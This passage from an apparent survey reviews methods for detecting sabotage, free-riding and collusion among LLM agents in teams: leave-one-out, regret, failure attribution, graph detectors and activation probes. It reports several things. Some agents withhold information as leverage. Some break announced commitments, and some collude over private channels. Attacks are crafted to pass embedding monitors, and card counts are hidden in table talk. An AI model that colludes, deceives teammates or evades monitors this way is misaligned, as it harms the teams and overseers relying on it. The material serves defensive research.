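An agent can also work hard and add little because its teammates would have given the same answer. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates the correlation between agents' answers in debates at 0.56 to 0.85, compared with 0.02 to 0.35 in groups of people. A standard formula for correlated votes gives the number of independent voters to which *n* agents are equivalent:

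*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation. Five debating agents are worth between 1.1 and 1.5 independent ones. The paper uses the name of a classic finding about human groups but makes no claim that the models are loafing. All five agents may be working fully and still have leave-one-out contributions close to zero, so a low contribution is weak evidence of free-riding when several agents do the same job.

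### Withheld effort and withheld help

*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* tests whether a model gives up its own reasoning when it believes that others have settled the question. Shehata and Li asked a single model, rather than a live team, to find an identifier by linking three facts in a system log, and planted a wrong identifier at the start of the prompt. They told the model that up to five named AI auditors would check its work. When they named two or more, they also told the model that all the auditors had agreed on the wrong identifier.

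With software bug reports as background text, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% with no auditors to 23% with two. Gemini 3.1 Pro never fell below 59% in any setting, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the wrong answer.

Shehata and Li call this cognitive loafing, but much of it looks like conformity. A single auditor with no stated opinion changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy usually dropped only when the auditors were said to agree, though the experiment never tested several auditors without that claim. On the bug-report tasks, GPT-5.4 also kept citing many of the correct facts while giving the wrong answer, which suggests it did the work and discarded the result rather than saving effort.

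The study also shows that visible reasoning can be a misleading measure of effort. On another dataset, GPT-5.4 cited almost none of the facts even without auditors, yet it answered every question correctly. A defender who treated short explanations as a sign of free-riding would have flagged it by mistake. The experiment produced wrong answers under social pressure, and the researchers scored them against a known solution. They did not try to detect a free-riding team member.

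In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) ran live teams of ten copies of one model for 20 rounds. Each agent held some of 100 pieces of information and had two tasks that each required four pieces. Agents could ask teammates for missing pieces, and sharing carried no penalty. The researchers told every agent to cooperate and maximise the team's total revenue. A simple program completed about 204 tasks by always asking, sharing and submitting.

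To separate unwillingness from incompetence, they automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system made all the requests and the agents only had to answer them. In the other, the system answered every request and the agents only had to ask and submit. The scores below are percentages of the program's result.

| Model | Normal play | System makes requests | System answers requests | Requests answered in normal play |
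|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 60.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | 45.4% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | 108.1% |

(The last figure exceeds 100% because Gemini also sent information that nobody had requested.)

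The evidence against o3 is strong. Its teams did almost as well as the program once the agents no longer depended on each other to share information. In their private notes, the o3 agents treated information as a bargaining chip, and 39% of these notes contained explicit talk of withholding or leverage. Neither Claude Sonnet 4 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote any notes with such talk.

In normal play, o3-mini answered 95% of requests, but its teams' output fell by two thirds when the system made the requests. Unwillingness to share doesn't easily explain both figures, so the automation may have changed the model's play in some other way.

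The experiment also exposes a weakness of cost metering. In normal play, o3's teams submitted only 45% of the tasks for which they had all the information, even though the second version of the game showed that they could do the work. A defender reading only the activity log would have mistaken the low rate for incompetence.

Yadav and colleagues tried two remedies that also help identify the cause. Paying an agent a tenth of a task's value for each piece it shared nearly tripled o3's output, while explaining the best strategy raised it by 83%. For GPT-5-mini, the instructions helped more than the payment, although the automated test had classed it as unwilling. The models all date from 2025, and the rates may not apply to their successors. The experiment detected which models withheld, but every member of a team ran on the same model, so there was no single free rider to find.

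In a public-goods game, each player decides how much to pay into a pool that benefits everyone. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) finds more free-riding among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This experiment, too, produced free-riding but did not test a detector. The game records every payment, so finding a low contribution takes only arithmetic.

### Comparing announcements with actions

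A defender can also compare what an agent announced with what it did. In the fishing game, for example, an agent agreed to catch one amount and took a different amount. This comparison doesn't require reruns or an estimate of the agent's contribution.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested how often models do what they announce. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then chose its real action. An agent broke its commitment if its action differed from its announcement, and the researchers counted the break as premeditated if the announcement also differed from the private plan. In the games with the most broken commitments, over 90% of the breaks met this definition. The plans are only text that the models wrote, so they don't prove intent, but a defender doesn't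 need them to find broken commitments.

A broken commitment can be harmless. In the Diner's Dilemma, agents split a restaurant bill equally, so each has a reason to order an expensive meal at the others' cost. Groups of five Llama-4-Maverick agents broke 98% of their announcements, usually by announcing an expensive meal and ordering a cheap one. They earned 2.99 points each per round, almost the 3.00 they would get if everyone ordered cheap meals every time. Five GPT-5.2 agents broke 97% of their announcements but ordered expensive meals, and earned only 2.00 points each. A useful check for broken commitments therefore has to flag an agent only if it took more or gave less than it had announced.

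An agent can also free-ride honestly. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 played together, both at first promised cheap meals but ordered expensive ones. By round 3, they truthfully announced the expensive meals. Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose to about 4 out of 5, and the check would have cleared them all, although their orders and payoffs had not changed.

Team averages can hide what one agent does to another. The table gives average payoffs per round in the same game, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

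| Team | Lone agent | Each of the other four | Team average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Claude, four GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One Llama, four GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 | 2.06 |
| One Llama, four Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 | 2.10 |

Llama appeared to rely on the other agents' announcements and ordered cheap meals, while they ordered expensive ones and split the bill with it. The team's average payoff was highest where Llama was worst off, so a defender who watched only the average would have preferred the most exploitative team. Detecting this exploitation requires measuring each agent's payoff separately.

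Shi and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own outcome, so their results show how selfish agents behave when they can mislead each other. The results provide little evidence about how often agents with a shared goal break promises.

### Regret against the best joint result

For some tasks, a defender can calculate the best result the team could have reached. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, used three such tasks: scheduling meetings, sharing out software tickets and transferring patients between hospitals. Each agent controls some of the choices, and the team's reward *F* is the sum of the agents' individual rewards. If *x* is the set of choices the team made and *x*\* the best possible set, the team's regret is

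*F*(*x*\*) − *F*(*x*).

Regret shows that there was a loss but not which agents to attribute it to, so the researchers also calculate how much more reward each agent could have had by changing only its own choice. They average this individual regret separately for the suspected colluders and for everyone else, then subtract the colluders' average from the others' to get the colluders' advantage. If the suspects could each have gained 0.1 and the others 0.3, the advantage is 0.2, which means the suspects did better under the arrangement than their teammates.

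The two measures detect different kinds of collusion. In the hospital task, the researchers told some colluders to enrich themselves without lowering the team's total reward. When these colluders included the agent that controls shared supplies, team regret stayed at the normal level, but the colluders usually had an advantage. The researchers told other colluders to damage the team even at their own expense. Those colluders raised team regret to between 0.16 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their own results suffered, so a defender looking only for an unfair advantage could have missed them.

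Nakamura and colleagues also gave two agents a private channel and compared the results with those of teams that had only a public channel. A language model scored the messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

| Instructions to the two agents | Models whose advantage rose | Models whose message score rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the team's task | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Maximise their joint reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

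The researchers conclude that most models show some tendency to collude without being told to, but the count of 11 out of 19 is weak support for this. If the private channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise for 11 or more models about a third of the time. The channel also gave the two agents more opportunity to coordinate, which could help them even if neither was trying to harm the team. For the instructed agents, a count of 15 or more would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

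Agents often planned to collude in their messages but then chose actions that did not favour them. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper", and it may happen because the agents coordinate badly or the plan isn't feasible. Across the 19 models, the message score and the advantage were almost unrelated (correlations of −0.24 without instructions and −0.14 with them). A monitor that only reads messages would therefore flag some agents that did no damage and miss others that gained an advantage without discussing it.

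The method assumes that the defender already knows which agents to suspect. A team of ten contains 45 possible pairs, and if the defender tested them all, some would show an advantage by chance. The method also needs a task with a known best result and rewards that a program can divide among the agents, which rules out most research and software projects.

### Finding the agent behind a failure

When the best result is unknown, a defender can start from a failure and work back through the log. This may identify an agent whose error or omission caused the failure, but it won't expose a free rider in a team that succeeds.

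The best agent accuracy given earlier for Zhang and colleagues comes from a method in which GPT-4o reads the whole log at once. The best step accuracy comes from one in which it reads one step at a time and stops at the first mistake it sees. In a third method, GPT-4o is repeatedly asked which half of the log contains the mistake. The table averages the results with and without access to the correct answer to the team's task.

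| Method | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams | Agent, hand-built team | Step, hand-built team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log | 52.7% | 13.0% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| One step at a time | 30.6% | 20.4% | 33.6% | 7.9% |
| Repeated halving | 37.1% | 20.3% | 44.0% | 6.9% |

Having GPT-4o read the whole log works best for naming the agent, because it can compare every agent's behaviour before it answers. This method is poor at finding the decisive step, and on the generated teams it does worse than guessing. Those teams' logs have at most 10 steps, while the hand-built team's logs run to 130. On the longest logs, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

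Combining the methods helps a little. When GPT-4o first named an agent from the whole log and then searched only that agent's steps, it found 12.3% of the decisive steps in the hand-built team's logs. The combination used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the log once.

People find the task hard too. Three experts needed 84 hours to label 184 failures, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them. So some of the models' apparent errors may be cases on which experts could reasonably disagree.

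The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many failures. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible for the hand-built team's failures. A developer could use this to decide which agent to improve first, but a saboteur that acts only once would not show up in such a count.

Accuracy remains modest in later tests. *DeFA* (2026) reran the step-by-step method on the same data with three models. They named the right agent in 41% to 47% of cases and the exact step in 22% to 27%. They came within three steps of the mistake about 60% of the time, which is often close enough for a developer who will read that part of the log. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports much lower accuracy for steps than for agents across all the methods it compares.

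A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, comes closer to sabotage because its errors were deliberate. According to *ReCast* (2026), it contains 12,326 failures, each created by inserting one error into a successful run. Its makers kept only the runs that then failed because of the error, so the cause is certain and the labels are more reliable than expert opinion. But every failure has a single cause, while *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) argues that failures in complex tasks often come from several errors that build on each other.

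A defender can test a diagnosis by repairing the suspected step and replaying the run. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores diagnoses by whether the repair corrects the result, but notes that a repair can work without addressing the original cause.

Replay can also fail the same way leave-one-out does. If two agents each make a mistake that would ruin the result on its own, correcting only one mistake doesn't fix the result, so neither agent appears responsible. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) deals with such interactions by estimating Shapley values for the steps of a run. So far its validation covers only artificial cases with known causes.

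## Anomalies in the pattern of messages

To measure contribution, a defender needs a score for the team's work, which many tasks don't provide. Without one, the defender can still look for agents whose messages differ from their teammates'. Graph-based detectors automate this comparison, and their developers report detection rates between about 70% and 95%. Most of their tests used attackers that argued conspicuously for a wrong answer. When other researchers used attackers whose messages resembled honest ones, two of the best-known detectors gave almost no benefit.

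### Turning a conversation into a graph

In a graph of a team's conversation, each agent is a node, and edges run from each agent to the agents that read its messages. A text encoder, which is a small language model, converts each message into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The detector attaches the embeddings to the nodes and edges as features.

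If two agents answer that Jupiter is the largest planet and a third argues at length for Saturn, the first two embeddings will be close together and the third further away. A graph neural network (GNN) also uses information about who has read whose messages. Each layer combines an agent's numbers with those of the agents whose messages it has read. After two layers, an agent's numbers also reflect those of its neighbours' neighbours.

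In most of these experiments, the researchers fix the communication graph in advance and assign some agents to be attackers. An attacker therefore writes to as many teammates as an honest agent in the same position would. The detector relies mainly on the text of the messages and uses the graph to determine which messages to compare.

### Learning from labelled attacks

G-Safeguard learns from conversations in which the attackers are known. After each round, its GNN updates the numbers *h*ᵢ for each agent *i*:

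*h*ᵢ(new) = COMB(*h*ᵢ, AGGR{*ψ*(*h*ⱼ, *e*ᵢⱼ)}).

Here *j* runs over the agents that send messages to *i*, and *e*ᵢⱼ represents the messages between the two. The function *ψ* combines each neighbour with its messages, AGGR pools the results, and COMB merges them with agent *i*'s own numbers. A final step converts the result into the probability that the agent is an attacker or has been misled by one. G-Safeguard then cuts the outgoing edges of the agents it flags, so they can still read messages but their teammates no longer receive theirs.

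In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated the training data with teams of GPT-4o-mini agents. In one attack, they gave some agents a wrong answer to defend and told them not to question it. In the others, the attacking agents passed on malicious instructions from a tool's output or relied on false documents planted in their memory. The table shows the share of agents with wrong or malicious output, averaged over four communication structures.

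| Model run by the agents | MMLU, start | MMLU, after three rounds | MMLU, with G-Safeguard | Malicious tools, after three rounds | Malicious tools, with G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19% | 33% | 20% | 38% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 24% | 11% | 10% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18% | 44% | 18% | 69% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9% | 42% | 8% | 52% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21% | 44% | 21% | 20% | 27% |

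On MMLU, G-Safeguard kept the share of wrong agents almost exactly at its starting level. It stopped errors from spreading but did not correct those already present.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a detector trained on one model's conversations also works on other models' conversations. The MMLU results support this, but the results for malicious tools are much weaker. G-Safeguard nearly eliminated these attacks in teams of GPT-4o-mini, the model it was trained on. In teams of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the attacks spread further with the defence than without it in all four structures. One possible reason is that the detector cut off honest agents whose warnings would have helped.

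The detector was trained on teams of eight but also worked in larger ones. It reduced the share of affected agents from 51% to 12% in a team of 65, and from 23% to 2% in a team of 80. In teams whose agents had different roles, it identified over 80% of attackers. The paper reports this figure as "recognition accuracy" and gives no separate false alarm rate.

Zhou and colleagues designed INFA-Guard to distinguish attackers from infected agents, which are honest agents that have started to repeat the attackers' claims. It predicts separately whether each agent is an attacker and whether it is infected, using a different branch of the network for each round. This lets it block the attackers while trying to restore the agents they have misled.

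### Learning what is normal

Labelled attacks are scarce outside the laboratory, and a detector trained on them may miss new kinds. Zhou, Wang and Yang (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, avoid labels by treating whatever is hard to predict as suspicious. Their system gives each agent a new node in every round, with edges from one round to the next. One network compresses the graph into a smaller set of numbers, and two others try to rebuild the messages' embeddings and the connections. The networks minimise the combined error

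*L* = *αL*(messages) + (1 − *α*)*L*(connections),

along with a term that rewards compression. The best results came with *α* between 0.3 and 0.5. Because a compressed version preserves common patterns best, an unusual agent produces a large error. GUARDIAN trains on the earlier rounds of the conversation it is monitoring and excludes the agent with the highest anomaly score from later rounds.

GUARDIAN's average detection rate was above 80%, with a peak of 94.7%. However, removing more agents raises the chance of catching an attacker, even if the agents are chosen at random. In a worked example, GUARDIAN removed a malicious agent after the first round and an honest but mistaken one after the second, leaving two of the original four. Removing two of four agents at random would catch a single attacker half the time, and would always remove at least one of the three honest agents, a false alarm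 rate of at least 33%.

Accuracy rose less than one might expect from the detection rates. With one malicious agent in a team of four GPT-4o agents, GUARDIAN scored 81.5% on MMLU, compared with 70.2% for an ordinary debate. But DyLAN, an existing team framework with no defence against attackers, scored 80.1%, and a version of GUARDIAN that used only the current round scored 80.5%. Across three models and three datasets, adding the conversation history raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points on average.

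The history may even have reduced accuracy in larger teams. In a test of ordinary errors in mathematics, with no attacker, the full system's accuracy fell from 56.2% with four GPT-3.5 agents to 45.5% with seven, while the version without history rose from 49.3% to 53.2%. Zhou, Wang and Yang describe performance as consistent across team sizes, which doesn't fit these figures.

*BlindGuard* (2025) also works without labelled attacks. It describes each agent by its own messages, those of its neighbours and the state of the whole team. The team's state is included to expose attackers that coordinate or influence others indirectly, which a detector that looked only at neighbours might miss.

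### Groups that support each other

Two attackers can do more than a single attacker by vouching for each other. Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) modelled three tactics in *GroupGuard*: creating a false impression of agreement, discrediting a particular teammate, and rejecting everything outsiders propose. They tested teams of five agents with two attackers.

Their defence, GroupGuard, has three stages:

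1. **Monitoring.** A language model labels each message as support, questioning or information, and a program builds a graph from these labels. It looks for small groups that support each other and question outsiders, and for agents that suddenly lose support while a few teammates attack them.
2. **Honeypots.** The system gives suspects multiple-choice questions designed to tempt an attacker into revealing its aim. The options range from harmless to malicious.
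3. **Pruning.** If the answers confirm the suspicion, the system permanently cuts the agent's outgoing edges.

For false agreement, the suspicion score of a group *C* is

*S*(*C*) = *α* · loyalty(*C*) + (1 − *α*) · aggression(*C*).

Loyalty is the total weight of support between members divided by |*C*|(|*C*| − 1), the number of ordered pairs in the group. Aggression is the average intensity with which members question outsiders who disagree.

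This score doesn't show which side is honest. Suppose three honest agents each support one another once and question both attackers once, while the two attackers support each other once and question each honest agent once. Both groups have a loyalty and an aggression of 1, so they get the same score. Agents that have all found the right answer naturally support each other, and they should question a teammate who argues for a wrong one. Even messages about a plot are weak evidence of damage, since Nakamura and colleagues found that colluding agents often failed to act on their plans.

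Detection therefore depends heavily on the honeypots. Against false agreement, monitoring the graph alone had a detection accuracy of 63.4%, and adding honeypots raised it to 83.2%. If accuracy means the share of agents classified correctly, a monitor that never flagged anyone would score 60%, because three of the five agents are honest, and monitoring the graph alone would improve on that by only 3.4 percentage points.

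Tao and colleagues call GroupGuard training-free, but they choose the honeypot questions by simulating agents whose identities they know. For each question *q*, they compute

*f*(*q*) = E[score of malicious agents] − E[score of honest agents],

where a more malicious answer gets a higher score, and search for the questions with the largest difference. The system therefore doesn't train a detector on labelled conversations, but it does need examples of attackers. Questions that expose the simulated attackers may not work on others.

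The 88% detection accuracy in the GroupGuard paper's abstract is the highest of nine averages, one for each combination of three attacks and three models. The lowest is 71.2%, and the mean is 80%, about the same as G-Safeguard's 79% in the same tests. In teams with a layered or star-shaped structure, GroupGuard reached about 91%. Like G-Safeguard, it stops flagged agents from influencing their teammates. In one test, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.1 teams recovered to 94.2% after this pruning.

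### How much does coordination help attackers?

Tao and colleagues report that group attacks succeed 5 to 15 percentage points more often than individual ones. With DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, the most effective individual attack misled the team on 31.6% of questions and the most effective group attack on 46.4%. But the individual attackers also had different instructions, such as stating false facts confidently or adopting a disruptive personality, so part of the difference may come from what the attackers said rather than from their cooperation.

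A retest by other researchers, *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found that cooperation had a much smaller effect. It again used two attackers in a team of five. Averaged over three models and three datasets, attackers imposed their chosen answer on 61.4% of questions when they acted independently and on 64.2% when they used the tactics from GroupGuard. When they used a new form of cooperation, adapting to each other's messages, the rate was 67.2%.

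The adaptive attackers lowered the share of questions the team answered correctly from 35.7% to 30.3%. The paper's abstract lists the relative drop as 5.34%, but that is the drop in percentage points, and the relative drop is 15%. Independent attackers had already caused most of the loss in accuracy.

### Correcting individual sentences

A flagged agent may still have written something useful, which its teammates lose if the defender cuts its edges. STAR, the defence that Luo and colleagues propose, corrects the false sentences and keeps the rest. A language model checks every sentence of a message in a single call. For each one, it decides whether the sentence is true, gives a confidence between 0 and 1, and writes a correction if needed. The suspicion score of agent *i* is

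Ωᵢ = Σ *ρ*ᵢₘ,

where the sum runs over the sentences *m* that the verifier judged false and *ρ* is its confidence. If the score exceeds a threshold, STAR adds the corrections to the message before teammates read it. It also excludes the agent from the team's final vote, so it does not rely on correction alone.

In one example, the team had to explain why a heavy metal band needed electricity at a stadium. The right answer was the concert, but an attacker argued that the building needed the power. The verifier accepted two sentences about lighting and sound equipment but rejected the conclusion with a confidence of only 0.4. Because the score is a sum, three doubtful remarks at 0.4 each count for more than one clear falsehood at 0.9. An honest agent that writes long, slightly careless messages could therefore look worse than an attacker that tells a single decisive lie.

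The table shows the average share of questions that teams answered correctly, calculated from the published results for three models and three datasets. ARGUS is another defence that uses a language model to inspect and correct messages.

| Defence | Independent attackers | Adaptive, cooperating attackers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 30.3% |
| Challenger and Inspector | 47.7% | 43.3% |
| ARGUS | 49.3% | 47.7% |
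| BlindGuard | 55.9% | 48.2% |
| G-Safeguard | 56.5% | 59.3% |
| STAR | 70.0% | 69.6% |

BlindGuard did about as well as G-Safeguard against independent attackers, without needing labelled attacks. But it did much worse than G-Safeguard when the attackers cooperated, which is disappointing because it looks at the whole team in order to catch coordination.

Most of STAR's benefit came from the corrections. Against cooperating attackers, its success rate was 62.7% when it corrected suspects' messages but let the suspects vote, and 42.5% when it excluded suspects from the vote without correcting their messages. STAR doubled the team's token use, while ARGUS multiplied it by almost eight.

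STAR's success depends on whether the verifier has the factual knowledge to recognise false statements. A verifier that can do this for a multiple-choice question can often answer the question itself. Luo and colleagues compare STAR with other team defences, but having the verifier answer alone would show how much the team added. They also report that STAR flagged more than 70% of malicious agents on every model and dataset. They call this detection accuracy, but it is recall, which does not count false alarms.

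Checking sentences for truth also wouldn't detect an agent that wastes time or withholds help, because everything such an agent writes may be true.

### When a bad message looks like a good one

Detectors that compare embeddings rely on bad messages looking different from good ones. In *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) argue that earlier tests made detection too easy, because honest agents exchanged short statements while attackers wrote long, persuasive ones. A detector might have learned to recognise only this difference in style.

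They support this with a simple bound. Suppose a detector accepts every message with a score of at least zero, and every honest message scores at least *γ*. If the score changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance between embeddings, the detector must also accept every message within a distance of

*γ*/*L*

of an honest one. Training on conspicuous attacks tends to give honest messages a comfortable margin, which makes *γ* large and leaves a wide zone in which a malicious message can pass. The bound doesn't show that messages in this zone do any harm, so the researchers tested this with three kinds of attack that made honest and malicious messages harder to separate.

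The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B teams on MMLU. The last column averages the three attacks.

| Defence | No attack | Conspicuous attack | Attacks that are harder to separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 21.4% | 38.8% |
| G-Safeguard | 68.0% | 42.4% | 39.3% |
| GUARDIAN | 67.0% | 34.2% | 32.6% |
| Confidence scores | 68.0% | 62.4% | 52.7% |

G-Safeguard recovered 21 percentage points under the conspicuous attack but only half a point under the others. GUARDIAN made the results worse, presumably by removing honest agents. The subtler attacks also did less damage when there was no defence, so an attacker must trade some damage for being harder to detect.

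The results varied between tasks and models. In teams of Qwen3-4B agents solving school mathematics problems, G-Safeguard raised accuracy from 80.6% to 89.3% even under the subtler attacks. But on average over all nine combinations of model and dataset, G-Safeguard raised accuracy by less than one point, and GUARDIAN lowered it by about four.

The distances between messages help explain why honest agents are at risk of being mistaken for attackers. Under the conspicuous attack, the average cosine distance between an honest message and an attacker's was 0.236. (Cosine distance is zero when two embeddings point in the same direction.) The average was 0.198 between two honest messages that supported different answers and 0.114 between two that supported the same answer. An honest dissenter therefore looks almost as unusual as an attacker, even when the attacker makes no attempt to blend in.

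### Confidence as a second signal

Zhang, Zheng and Chen propose using the agent's own uncertainty while it writes. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The entropy of these probabilities,

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

is high when the model hesitates between several tokens. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.06. The method averages the highest entropies in a message and converts the result into a confidence score. The system then either withholds messages with low confidence or shows the score to the other agents so that they can discount them. This might work because a model that argues for an answer it would not otherwise give has to choose less natural words.

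Confidence scores raised accuracy in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 11 points on average. But the researchers designed their attacks to defeat embeddings, not confidence scores, so the comparison favours their own method. Confidence scores may also flag an honest agent that hesitates over a hard question, and miss a saboteur that merely delays the work and has no reason to hesitate. The defender needs token probabilities too, which the researchers could get through GPT-4o-mini's API but not every provider offers. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) also tests attacks that mimic the style of harmless messages, and tries to detect them from the models' activations.

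Both signals become less reliable as a conversation continues. The researchers scored each one on how well it separated attackers from honest agents, apparently on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Under the subtler attacks, the score for embeddings fell from 0.60 to 0.50 by the third round. The score for confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.55, because honest agents had begun to repeat the attackers' claims or to hesitate themselves. Withholding low-confidence messages from the start kept this score at 0.75. Both signals weakened fastest in teams where everyone could write to everyone. These teams ended up giving the attacker's answer in 48% of cases, compared with 18% for teams arranged in a chain. Monitoring therefore has to start with the first messages, particularly in a decentralised team.

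### When most of the agents are bad

Comparison with teammates also assumes that most of them are good. GUARDIAN learns what is normal from the conversation it monitors. If four of five agents repeat the same falsehood, that falsehood becomes the pattern GUARDIAN reconstructs best, and the one honest agent gets the highest anomaly score. Removing that agent would leave only agents that repeat the falsehood.

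The tests of GroupGuard and STAR used two attackers among five agents, just short of a majority. STAR should cope better with more attackers, since it checks each sentence against the verifier's own knowledge rather than the other agents' messages. G-Safeguard can in principle recognise a style of attack from its training data however many agents use it, but its GNN still combines each agent's messages with those of its neighbours, most of which would be malicious if attackers were in the majority.

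## Reading the models' internal activations

The detectors in the last section fail when a saboteur writes the way honest agents do. A defender who runs the models can also read the models' activations. In several laboratory tests, detectors that use activations separated colluding agents from honest ones almost perfectly. But when other researchers added agents that had received the same secret instruction and refused to follow it, two of these detectors barely distinguished the agents that refused from the colluders.

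### Activations and linear probes

A language model passes every token through a stack of layers. At each layer the token has an activation, a list of several thousand numbers that the next layer uses as input. The activation at the latest token depends on all the text so far, including a system prompt that the agent's teammates cannot see.

A linear probe is a small classifier that turns an activation *h* into a score,

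*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*.

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the results and then adds a constant *b*. Suppose activations had only three numbers, the weights were (1, −0.5, 2) and *b* was −1. An activation of (0.8, 0.4, 0.6) would score 0.8, and one of (0.2, 0.9, 0.1) would score −1.05. Researchers collect activations from agents they know to be honest or malicious, then use a training procedure, usually logistic regression, to find weights that give the malicious agents high scores and the honest ones low scores.

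A probe might expose a saboteur whose text shows no sign of sabotage, because the model still has to use the hidden aim to work out what to write. But probes need access to the model's weights, which rules them out for most teams built on commercial APIs unless the provider runs the probe.

### Combining the scores of a team

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained a probe to separate colluders from honest agents in teams of four, two of which colluded. They then tried five ways to turn the agents' activations into one score for the team:

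- **Peak Suspicion** takes the highest probe score.
- **Deception Split** subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.
- **Asymmetry Probe** feeds the mean, range and variance of the scores, along with the Deception Split, into a second classifier.
- **Sorted Concatenation** orders the agents by score, joins their full activations into one long list, compresses it and trains a classifier on the result.
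- **Activation Alignment** ignores the probe and measures how similar the agents' activations are, averaged over all pairs.

If the agents score 2.0, 1.6, 0.2 and 0.0, Peak Suspicion is 2.0 and Deception Split is 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7. If an unfamiliar task raised all four scores to 2.0, Peak Suspicion would stay at 2.0 but Deception Split would drop to zero. But Deception Split assumes the defender knows how many agents collude. Rose and colleagues argue that no known method is best for every group size and signal strength.

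### Three tiers of collusion

Their benchmark, NARCBench, has three tiers. In Core, a committee discusses one of 50 cases from 17 fields, such as medicine and finance, and votes between two options. The colluders first agree in a private channel to push the worse option. Transfer has six other kinds of task, including code review, news framing and stock manipulation. In Stego, one player at a blackjack table counts cards and hides the count in ordinary table talk, and a partner uses it to size bets. Every scenario has a version without colluders. The researchers trained the probes on Core and used them on the other tiers without retraining.

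The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC among the five methods. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen collusion run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Model run by the agents | Core | Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
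| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

The Stego results are striking because the collusion is hard to detect from the table talk. Claude Sonnet, given examples from the probes' training data, caught only 11 of the 20 collusion runs. However, the best method varied by model. On Transfer, Activation Alignment was the worst of the five methods for three of the models and the best for GPT-OSS-20B. A defender who had to choose a method in advance could have done much worse than the top of each range.

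A high AUROC can also hide poor detection at low false alarm rates. On the Transfer tier, the best method for Llama-3.1-70B caught only 38% of collusion runs at a false alarm rate of 1%. The 1% false alarm rate is itself uncertain because the tier has only 36 honest runs. A single false alarm would put the rate above 1%, and even zero false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of up to 8%.

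Collusion on Transfer was even harder to detect in larger teams. With eight Qwen3-32B agents, two to four of them colluding, AUROC ranged from 0.42 to 0.74 on Transfer but stayed close to 1 on Stego.

### Distance from a normal agent

A defender may have no examples of colluders to train on. AcMAS, the system in *When Agents Go Rogue*, compares each agent with a record of normal behaviour instead. It scales the activations from about 100 harmless runs to length one and averages them into a prototype *μ*. An agent's distance from this prototype is

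*δ* = 1 − (*h*/‖*h*‖) · *μ*,

where ‖*h*‖ is the length of the activation. AcMAS flags the agent if *δ* exceeds 0.12, a threshold the researchers set on validation data. In teams that work in rounds, it keeps updating the prototype with agents it has judged normal.

The researchers attacked teams of GPT-OSS-20B agents through prompts, tool outputs and memory, writing the malicious text to resemble ordinary content. For example, when the question was whether hertz measure pitch, they planted textbook-like passages suggesting that pitch depends on much more than frequency. The table gives the range over five datasets.

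| Detector and type of team | F1 | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AcMAS, agents act in rounds | 93–95% | 93–95% | 4–6% |
| AcMAS, agents act at any time | 92–94% | 92–94% | 5–7% |
| G-Safeguard, agents act in rounds | 69–74% | 78–82% | 20–26% |
| G-Safeguard, agents act at any time | 41–46% | 49–55% | 45–50% |

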